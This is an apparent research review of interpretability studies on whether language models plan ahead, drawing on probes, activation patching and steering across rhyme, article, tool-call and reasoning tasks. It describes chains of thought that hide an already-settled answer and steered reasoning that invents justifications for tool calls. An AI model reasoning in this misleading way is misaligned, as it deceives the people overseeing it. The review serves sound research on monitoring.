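In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problems of probes altogether. They compressed all the hidden states from a prompt into one of 256 codes, and each later final-layer state into one of 64. They estimated the mutual information between the two codes to measure how much information the computation on the prompt carries about later steps.

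In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but it stayed high for later steps in models that had to find a route through a network of numbered points. On short routes, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

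Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes on the grammar task, with inconclusive results. Probes for upcoming tokens were clearly better than chance only for the next token. Probes for later hidden states had similar errors at every distance, so they gave no useful estimate of how far ahead the model computes. The researchers explain that such errors depend on how variable the target is. For example, if a later token is always a full stop, a probe will predict it perfectly without learning anything from the hidden state. This is a fair criticism of raw scores, although comparing the probe with a constant guess would reveal this case.

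Mutual information doesn't distinguish a plan from the prompt either. In the route-finding task, the prompt lists every connection, so it already determines which routes are correct. A hidden state that merely kept the relevant part of that list would also share information with later steps. The researchers say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

Another of their tests controls for this much better. Each prompt contained two correct routes and a decoy that started at the same place but never reached the goal. On problems that ordinarily trained models solved, their hidden states revealed 7.6 times as much about the correct route they didn't take as about the decoy when the routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when the routes were long. Since both the correct route and the decoy are in the prompt, the difference suggests that the models had done some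 computation to distinguish them before answering.

This still may not require much foresight. On a short route, the second intermediate point connects directly to the goal, so a model could favour it just by marking the goal's neighbours. The ratio is much lower on long routes, where more points lie further from the goal, which fits this simpler explanation.

### An experiment that would separate the two

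The missing test for length is a comparison between two models of similar size, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. It could work like this:

1. Choose several thousand prompts that don't ask for a particular length, and sample at least ten answers to each from both models.
2. Use each model's median length for a prompt as the label, so that the probe isn't penalised for random variation.
3. Train the same kind of probe on each model's hidden states, once to predict that model's lengths and once to predict the other's.
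4. Train a language model that reads only the prompt to predict the same lengths.
5. Report the results separately for prompts where the two models' typical lengths differ.

The last step matters because similar models may plan similar answers. Olmo's hidden states could then predict the lengths of Llama's answers even if both models were planning. Where their answers differ, neither model's hidden states should predict those lengths better than the other's if they contain only information about the question.

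If Olmo's states predicted the lengths of Llama's answers to those prompts as well as Llama's own states did, and the reverse was also true, the probes would most likely be detecting information about the question. If each model's states were clearly better at predicting the lengths of its own answers, they would contain something specific to that model. This could still be a general habit, such as writing long answers about geometry, which the text-only model in step 4 could learn from examples. The evidence for a plan would therefore be strongest if the model's own states also predicted length better than the text-only model did.

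Researchers could also find out without a probe when the length becomes settled. They could cut an answer off after 10, 20 or 50 tokens, sample the rest ten times from each point, and measure how much the final lengths still vary. The same method works for a multiple-choice answer. If researchers sample 100 responses from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any explanation, and 95 of them choose option B, the choice is nearly settled at that point, and it makes sense to look there for a state that controls it. To find out whether the state a probe reads controls the choice, researchers have to change that state and see whether the choice changes.

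## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

Dong and colleagues left open whether the information their probes decoded affects what a model writes. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal stories. They gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the prompts that led to one of the model's four most common animals, and trained a small neural network to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

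On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first, much like their result. It scored near 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 sizes (chance is about 0.25).

### Moving the end of one story prompt into another

Suppose one prompt leads a model to write about a fox and another leads it to write about an owl. Hanna and Ameisen ran the model on the owl prompt and saved the hidden states at its last token, at every layer. They then ran the model on the fox prompt, replaced the hidden states at its last token with the saved ones, and let the model write its sentence. Because they replaced every layer, they didn't need to know which layer held the information. If those states determine the animal, the new sentence should mention an owl.

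The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and fewer than 30% of the stories ended up with any different animal.

Some of the matches may also be due to chance. If a patch changed the animal in 30% of cases, and the new animal was equally likely to be any of the other three, 10% of all stories would match the other prompt by chance. The patch also forces the sentence to begin with the same token as the owl sentence, which alone could change the story. Patching in states from a second fox prompt would show how often this kind of disturbance changes the animal, but Hanna and Ameisen don't report such a control.

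Llama-3-8B responded to the patch more than the Qwen3 models did, though its rate was still under 10%. It is the only model in this test that Dong and colleagues had also used, so a defender of response planning could argue that the other models they studied might give stronger evidence of planning.

The other reply is that the information may sit at several tokens. The patch changes only the state at the last token, so the model can still attend to the opening sentence of the fox story while it writes. It may have worked out a suitable animal there, in which case the state at the end of the prompt could be a copy that the model hardly needs. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features help to determine the animal, researchers would have to change all of them to see a strong effect. On this account, the model may still have chosen the animal early, but the state the probe reads has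 little influence on the story.

The wording of the stories also makes Hanna and Ameisen doubt that they involve planning. One continuation of a prompt about a girl and her father polishing their car was that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". The words before "fox" would suit a cat or a squirrel just as well, so the model could have written them before choosing the fox. This suggests that the stories may fail Hanna and Ameisen's second condition for latent planning, which is that the plan shapes the text leading up to the planned word. However, a writer who had chosen the fox from the start could also have written "small, curious", so the example doesn't rule out an early choice.

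The test covers only one of Dong and colleagues' six attributes. Patching would matter more for the multiple-choice task, because people might rely on the explanation the model writes before its choice. The steering experiment on length in *How Much is Left?* wasn't confined to the end of the prompt, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### A plan that reaches one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found much better evidence that a model uses such information in a simpler task, where it has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant" for the person who handles financial records.

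They wrote 458 descriptions of this kind, and "a" is the correct article for 353 of them. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Every Qwen3 model did well on "a", but only the larger ones did well on "an". The 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases where it was correct, the 8- and 4-billion versions did so less often, and the 1.7- and 0.6-billion versions always wrote "a".

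In a similar task, small models had to complete a sentence about how many dogs remained after four of five had left. They produced the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so being unable to work out what comes next isn't the only reason they fail.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find out how the larger models get the article right. A transcoder is a separate network that approximates one of the model's MLPs using a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each transcoder for Qwen3 has 163,840 features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words that it makes more likely. In Qwen3-14B, the prompt about financial records activated features for accounting. These activated features that make words beginning with "acc" more likely, which in turn activated features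 that make "an" more likely.

The researchers then checked whether these features affect the output. They defined planning features as those that are active at the last token of the prompt and either make the expected noun more likely or respond to it in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They made two changes:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero.
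- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied its planning features by five.

Removing the planning features made the right article less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, but almost only when the right article was "an". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs the noun only to switch to "an". Boosting random features didn't help. Boosting the planning features worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, which suggests that they have a similar mechanism but don't activate it reliably. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

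Hanna and Ameisen tested a less interesting explanation, that the direction of the "accountant" feature happens to lie close to that of the word "an", so the feature raises the probability of "an" directly. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through later features, such as those for "an".

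This meets both of their conditions, and most people can follow the resulting explanation that the model wrote "an" partly because it was going to write "accountant". However, the model plans only one word ahead, and this ability doesn't extend to all similar tasks. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, even the largest models got "la" right no more than 60% of the time. They had few planning features for this task, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common cases where planning improves their predictions most.

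Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar effects in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of a question, for example from an answer of "elephant" towards "whale". All of the models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. A model can shift its average use of an article without choosing the right one consistently, so this result need not conflict with the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models never write "an" when they should. Maar and colleagues also gave every model two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an".

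The researchers used a counting task to check whether the steering had changed the planned answer or only the word before it. Gemma3-27B was asked how many of seven keys were left after someone lost four. Steering towards the wrong answer of one made the model write "is" in 93% of its responses and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore couldn't have caused the wrong answer, so the steering must have changed some representation of the answer.

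That example was unusually strong. Across all the questions whose answer was three, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering from one to three changed the verb to "are" in about half of the responses but never changed the number. Much of the effect may therefore be on the verb alone.

### Where models keep a rhyme

Couplets allow for longer plans, because several words separate the line break from the rhyme. Interest in them grew after Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Maar and colleagues describe that work, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that described hunger as "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed these features, the line often ended in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed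 too, so that hunger became "a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

This would be latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since the representation affected both the rhyme and the words leading to it. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from one model, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed. Later studies have therefore used open models.

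Ma and Rui first used probes to predict later tokens. In ordinary text, their control, the probes couldn't usefully predict a token eight places ahead. A probe at the line break of a couplet predicted the rhyming word far better, even though that word also comes about eight tokens later.

The control shows that models don't store every later word in advance, but not that they have chosen a rhyme, because the first line already narrows the options. A text-only predictor that saw "fright" could also do better than guessing from word frequency. Probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, which is more informative. In Gemma-3, this difference grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter version to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear difference. This suggests that the models collect information about the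 rhyme at the line break in particular.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to see which models use that information there. They took five pairs of first lines with different rhymes, replaced the hidden states at one token in one line with those from the other, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other first line instead. The table shows the results of replacing the states in all layers at once.

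| Model | Patched at the last word of the line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

All of these models use the rhyme sound of the last word, but only Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected up to 63% of its rhymes. The uncertainty is large because the test used only five pairs of lines, but even the low end of the 95% interval (48% to 78%) is far above the figures for the other models. Steering at each position gave the same pattern.

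Patching at different layers also shows when the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to attention heads, the parallel units in an attention step, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one attends from the line break to the last word, and changed only what the top five pass along. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

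Maar and colleagues reached a similar result by steering. Adding a vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 of their models. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3-27B and Gemma2-9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so their finding that only one model uses the line break applies only to the models they tested. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2-9B does and Llama-3 70B doesn't.

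Signs of this difference appear even without an intervention. Maar and colleagues looked at features from sparse autoencoders, which do for a hidden state what transcoders do for an MLP. One feature in Gemma2-9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break.

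These results also help to interpret the animal stories. The line break is the last token of the couplet prompt, so patching all layers there is the same intervention that Hanna and Ameisen used on the stories. In Qwen3-14B, it redirected only 7% of the rhymes, while patching the last word of the first line redirected 63%. A small effect at the last token therefore doesn't show that the model never uses the information, and the animal could depend on states at earlier tokens. In both cases, though, a probe on the last token finds information that the model mostly doesn't use there.

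### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Three papers on planning in language models report experiments that mostly agree, though their conclusions sound incompatible. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen write that even large Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui find a causally active planning site at the line break in only one model.

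Part of the difference is whether using the last word of the first line counts as planning. Maar and colleagues steer a model at "brick" so that it rhymes with "pain", and they treat the state they change as a representation of the planned rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as the model conditioning on the rhyme word, which seems more accurate. Any system that rhymes has to use the sound of the word it is rhyming with, even if it looks that word up only at the end of the second line. Changing the state at "brick" could make the model behave as if the first line had ended in "pain".

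Maar and colleagues also differ in how they test whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. They delete the first line and the final word of the second, then ask the model to supply that word again. If the remaining text reads "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the model is likely to write "light" even though the line it should rhyme with is gone. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often as it had produced the original one without steering.

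Hanna and Ameisen left the first line unchanged and steered the model toward a different rhyme by weakening the features for the original sound at the end of that line and strengthening those for another. This produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets in their larger models, which rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, and had the model complete each while still steering it. If the new line prepared better for the new rhyme, it should have led to that rhyme more often than the original line did, but it did not.

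This test is harder to pass. The steering is still active while the model completes the line, so the model may produce the new rhyme even if the preceding words fit it poorly. Maar and colleagues' test removes that influence and can detect weaker preparation, but it can't show whether the preparation began at the start of the line or two words before the end.

The evidence mostly suggests that models prepare a rhyme near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line nears its end, some features cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" becomes active slightly earlier and leads to a short phrase such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme in Gemma2-9B to two attention heads, which also affected word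 choice mainly towards the end of the line. Both teams therefore found preparation over a few words, and they differ only in how much preparation they call planning.

The models also differ, whichever definition is used. Two teams using different methods found that Gemma3-27B uses the line break while the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models don't. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use it too, but it may also rely on the last word of the line, which Lindsey and colleagues didn't examine.

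Models may also differ in how specific their plans are. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Gemma3-27B, less than when they steered between different rhyme sounds. In the couplet about fright, the state at the line break probably promotes the rhyme sound more than the word "night" itself. Haiku's "rabbit" features seem more specific, and Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for individual words may increase with model size.

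### Which parts of a probe's reading affect the answer

A probe can combine information that the model uses with information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in a probe for truthfulness.

They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". A linear probe on the hidden state at layer 20 could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the hidden state as a sum:

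H ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current input. Most of the f values are zero. If w is the probe's direction, its score is approximately a sum of the same kind:

w·H ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They then ranked them by how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change if the feature became slightly more or less active. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

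Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped about 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for 16 random features. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped working.

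The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Sets of 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and sets of 28 probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore have some influence, but less than the shared ones.

Part of the gap arises because ranking features by w·d alone ignores how active they are. For example, a feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.09 to the probe's score, but it ranks above a feature with w·d = 0.3 and an activity of 5, which contributes 1.5. For comparison, the researchers therefore also trained a filter that selects features by their actual contribution to the score.

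| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features that line up best with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score also flipped the most answers of any features when removed. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped only slightly more, 18.1%. So this probe did find information that the model uses, and the paper's title makes the result sound more negative for probes than it is. But inspecting the probe's weights failed to show which features matter. The features that line up best with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features did but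 flipped only half as many answers.

Removing the shared features mostly made the model say "False" more often and didn't make it more honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". That is plausible, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could flip in that direction. As a share of the answers that could flip, the rates are 12% and 4%.

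More than 80% of the answers stayed the same even with the whole direction removed. The model may hold the same information in other directions, or restore it in later layers. The study covers only one layer of one model. The autoencoder also reproduces the hidden state imperfectly, and the part it leaves out may influence the answers too.

### What a successful intervention shows

When a patch redirects the output, the inserted state was enough to change it in that setting, but researchers still have to rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word of the line with zeros, and separately with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements almost never produced the other rhyme, while the state from a line with that rhyme produced it in up to 96% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, so the effect depended on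 what the inserted state contained.

But a whole hidden state contains more than the property a probe detects. The state at the end of a line about fear includes the line's mood and topic as well as its sound. This matters little in the couplets, because the output has to match a specific sound. In the animal stories, a successful patch would have been harder to interpret, since the inserted state might have changed the animal by changing the story's setting. Patching only the directions that the probe uses would be a more precise test.

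A successful intervention may also put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself, especially when researchers exaggerate a feature. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied planning features by five for the articles. For the rhymes, they multiplied the new features by seven and the original ones by minus three, although these features are never negative in normal operation. They report that when they steered too hard towards a word, the model sometimes wrote only that word or put it where it didn't fit. Even when the output reads well, the response to a fivefold boost shows what the model can do with a feature but not how much it relies on that feature at its usual strength.

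States copied from another run are less artificial because the model produced them. The combination is still unusual, since the line break may carry the rhyme of "fear" while the word before it is "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the state at the line break or responds to it only when that state has been replaced.

Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3-27B from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line of a couplet, and it still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked only the last word of the first line, but not when they blocked both. The second line matched its rhyme best when the model could attend to both tokens, so the model seems to use each to some extent, though either is enough for the rhyme itself. An explanation that a couplet's rhyme came from the line break may be true, but it would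 be wrong to add that the model couldn't have rhymed without it.

### What a failed intervention shows

The same experiment shows why a failed ablation is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation. Patching the line break token redirects most of Gemma3-27B's rhymes, but the model has a second source of the same information. If Maar and colleagues had blocked only the line break, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use it.

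Patches can fail for a similar reason. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-27B, no head had a measurable effect. Replacing the top three together did almost nothing, but replacing five redirected 46% of the rhymes. The single-head results alone would have suggested that attention heads don't carry the rhyme to the line break.

Removing more features can also hide an effect. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of their shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. Removing the last features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect of removing the others.

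A failed patch is better evidence that a model doesn't use a state if the same method succeeds on a state the model is known to use. Ma and Rui's patches at the line break failed in Qwen3-32B, but their patches at the last word worked in the same model and on the same couplets. The failure therefore can't be due to a faulty method or a model that doesn't rhyme, and it is good evidence that this model makes little use of the line break. The animal-story test has no such comparison. Patching every layer rules out a wrong choice of layer, but nobody has shown which token to patch to change the animal.

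Researchers could test this by adapting the attention experiment to the stories. They would let the model read the whole prompt normally, then stop it from attending to the opening sentence while it writes the continuation. If the model still wrote about a fox as often as before, the state at the end of the prompt would contain a usable copy of the choice, even if the model usually relies on the opening sentence. If it wrote about a fox no more often than it does after other openings, the information the probe finds would not be enough on its own to make the model write about a fox.

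## Do hidden states reveal more than the model's own words?

An operator who wants to know what a model is about to do can ask it, or read the chain of thought it writes before its answer. Both methods need less preparation than training a probe and produce sentences that people can check, so a probe is only worth training if it reveals something these methods miss.

### Asking a model how long its answer will be

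Dong and colleagues made this comparison for answer length. They asked tuned models to estimate how many tokens their answer to an UltraChat prompt would take before answering. They gave base models a few worked examples with the correct lengths. They then compared each estimate with the length of the answer the same model had written earlier, when it had not been asked for an estimate.

The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the real lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. On the same dataset, the probes had reached correlations of 0.41 to 0.64 for base models and 0.80 to 0.85 for tuned ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their answers than they can explicitly access.

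However, the probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on many examples of the model's own answers and their lengths. The tuned models were given no such examples, and the base models were given only a few. The estimates also came from a separate run from the answers the researchers measured. Having to state a length first may change how much a model then writes, so its estimate could be right for that answer but wrong for the measured one.

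Models may also be bad at counting in tokens, but this explains less than one might expect, because a model only has to rank the lengths correctly to score well. A model that gave nearly the same round number for every question would score near zero.

The scores are so low that they probably reflect the method of asking more than what the models know. An answer's length is partly predictable from the question. In *How Much is Left?*, predictions based only on the length and vocabulary of maths problems achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a constant guess. If a model's estimates don't correlate with length at all, they don't reflect even what a reader could see in the prompt.

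A fairer test would train a copy of the model, on the same examples as the probe, to state the lengths of the original's answers. If the copy did as well as the probe, the gap would be due to how the researchers asked the question. If it did much worse, that would be better evidence that hidden states contain something the model can't easily put into words.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

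*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chain of thought reveals the answer as soon as the model has it. The study used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

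The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Attention probe:** a probe that reads the hidden states of all tokens up to the cut and outputs a probability for each option. The researchers trained it only on MMLU questions.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers end the reasoning at the cut and make the same model choose a letter immediately.
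- **Monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning up to the cut and names the option the text seems to favour, or "N/A" if there is no clear sign.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, while the monitor became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

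Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its answer is already decodable. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B over 90% probability from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

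Larger models seem to do this more. The best probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the whole chain of thought, was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. This makes sense if small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall.

The same type of probe reached only 28% with random labels, so it doesn't succeed by memorising. But that control can't show whether the probe has found DeepSeek-R1's choice or just the correct answer. A strong model gets most MMLU questions right, so another strong model could often predict its answer by solving the question itself. Gemini, the monitor, could have done this, but it was instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The gap between the probe and Gemini therefore shows how little DeepSeek-R1 had disclosed in its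 text, but doesn't show how well a reader could have predicted its answer.

Forced answering, which interrupts the model and asks for its answer, challenges the probe even more directly because it requires no access to hidden states. On MMLU, it was also accurate from the beginning. When the two methods disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, forced answering was right more often. The written reasoning may therefore leave out an answer that the model would give if asked. In the smaller models, forced answering did worse than the probe, perhaps because the interruption puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

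The probe's main advantage over asking the model is that it takes little enough compute to run continuously. Its confidence closely matched how often it was right, so an operator can stop the reasoning once the probe is confident enough and use its prediction as the answer. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 68%, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond cut it by 50%. Both kept 97% of the model's accuracy, so a model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get about 87% right. Boppana and colleagues' headline figures are reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", so the saving depends on the threshold.

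This method only works when the possible answers are known in advance, and the user gets an answer letter without a complete argument for it. The text it cuts off may also have been useful. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an option that would have been right in Python 2. The text then discussed how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

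Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to check whether expressions of doubt in the text are genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common in these responses as in the others (0.020 against 0.045 per step of reasoning). So when DeepSeek-R1 writes that it is reconsidering, its answer is more likely to be unsettled. The researchers couldn't establish whether the written doubt comes before or after the change in the hidden states, because the order varied between models and datasets.

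### Decisions to use a tool

Many models can also act, for example by calling a program that sends a message or changes a setting, and a mistake there can do more harm than a wrong multiple-choice answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether models decide to make such a tool call before they start to reason about it. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, a benchmark of requests with lists of available tools, and on a second set they built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

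A linear probe trained on the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. This early prediction matched a probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each position in the reasoning. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way in and recovered later. Dong and colleagues had found a similar dip, but they had reused probes trained mostly on other positions. Since the dip also appears with probes trained for each position, that mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The information may still be available at earlier tokens, which a probe on a single token can't read.

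The study has no text-only baseline, though one would probably do well. Some When2Call prompts come with no tools, so the model has nothing to call. For the second benchmark, the researchers combined requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can. A probe could do well by detecting the type of request, even if the hidden states didn't encode a decision about whether to call a tool.

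The researchers then steered the models in both directions, using the difference between the average hidden states before "call" and "no call" decisions. The table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model | Benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
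| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract reports a range of 7–79%, though the lowest rate at full strength with reasoning on is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as causal evidence for an early decision, but they added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning and answer. The flips show that the direction can influence the decision, but the influence may have come at any point. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning than without it (62% against 29% for added tool calls on When2Call), possibly because the vector had more text to act on. Steering only the last token of the prompt would test the claim properly.

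Steering changed the model's written reasoning as well as its action. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", the only tool available was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, but then reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 161 flips towards a tool call, and in 156 of these the reasoning either invented support for the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Of 88 flips away from a tool call, the reasoning invented support in only 4 and dismissed an obstacle in none. The rest showed long hesitation, wavering or a fluent argument for the new choice.

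Part of this difference probably comes from the task, since doubt is enough to justify not calling a tool, while calling an unsuitable one is hard to justify without inventing something. But the examples show that a chain of thought can contain a plausible reason for an action that steering caused. They don't show how often reasoning misleads in this way without steering.

### A decision that forms while the model reasons

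Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found almost no sign of an early decision in Qwen3-8B. The model read part of a group conversation and decided whether to contribute or stay silent, either with or without writing out its reasoning first.

They used a stricter test than the tool-call study. They compared their linear probes with a text-only baseline that used word frequencies. They also compared conversations only within the same family, because the silent examples often came from ordinary background dialogue and a probe could have learned to recognise that dialogue.

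| Model and position | Probe, AUROC | Prompt text only, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, before it starts | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| With reasoning, 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 | 0.631 |
| With reasoning, after it ends | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Version trained to decide immediately, before it decides | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The difference of 0.033 before reasoning is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Even three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did only slightly better than a predictor given only the prompt's text.

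The score of 0.997 comes from a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned to output its decision without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the original model spoke at almost every opportunity, including 99% of those where it should have stayed silent. In the fine-tuned version, the next token after the prompt is the decision, so the hidden state has to contain it. The result is a useful check that the probe can detect a decision when one exists, but it isn't evidence of advance planning.

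The probe's score of 0.976 after reasoning shows that the decision became readable during the reasoning, but not that hidden states contained more than the written text. The text-only baseline saw the prompt but not the reasoning, which may have ended with a conclusion such as "I should stay silent". Someone who read that sentence might have predicted the decision as well as the probe did.

Before the model began to reason, its hidden state already contained some information about what the conversation needed. A probe could identify which of five kinds of contribution was needed, such as a factual correction or a definition, with 51% accuracy, compared with about 29% when the researchers shuffled the labels. But the hidden state at that point contained little information about whether the model would speak.

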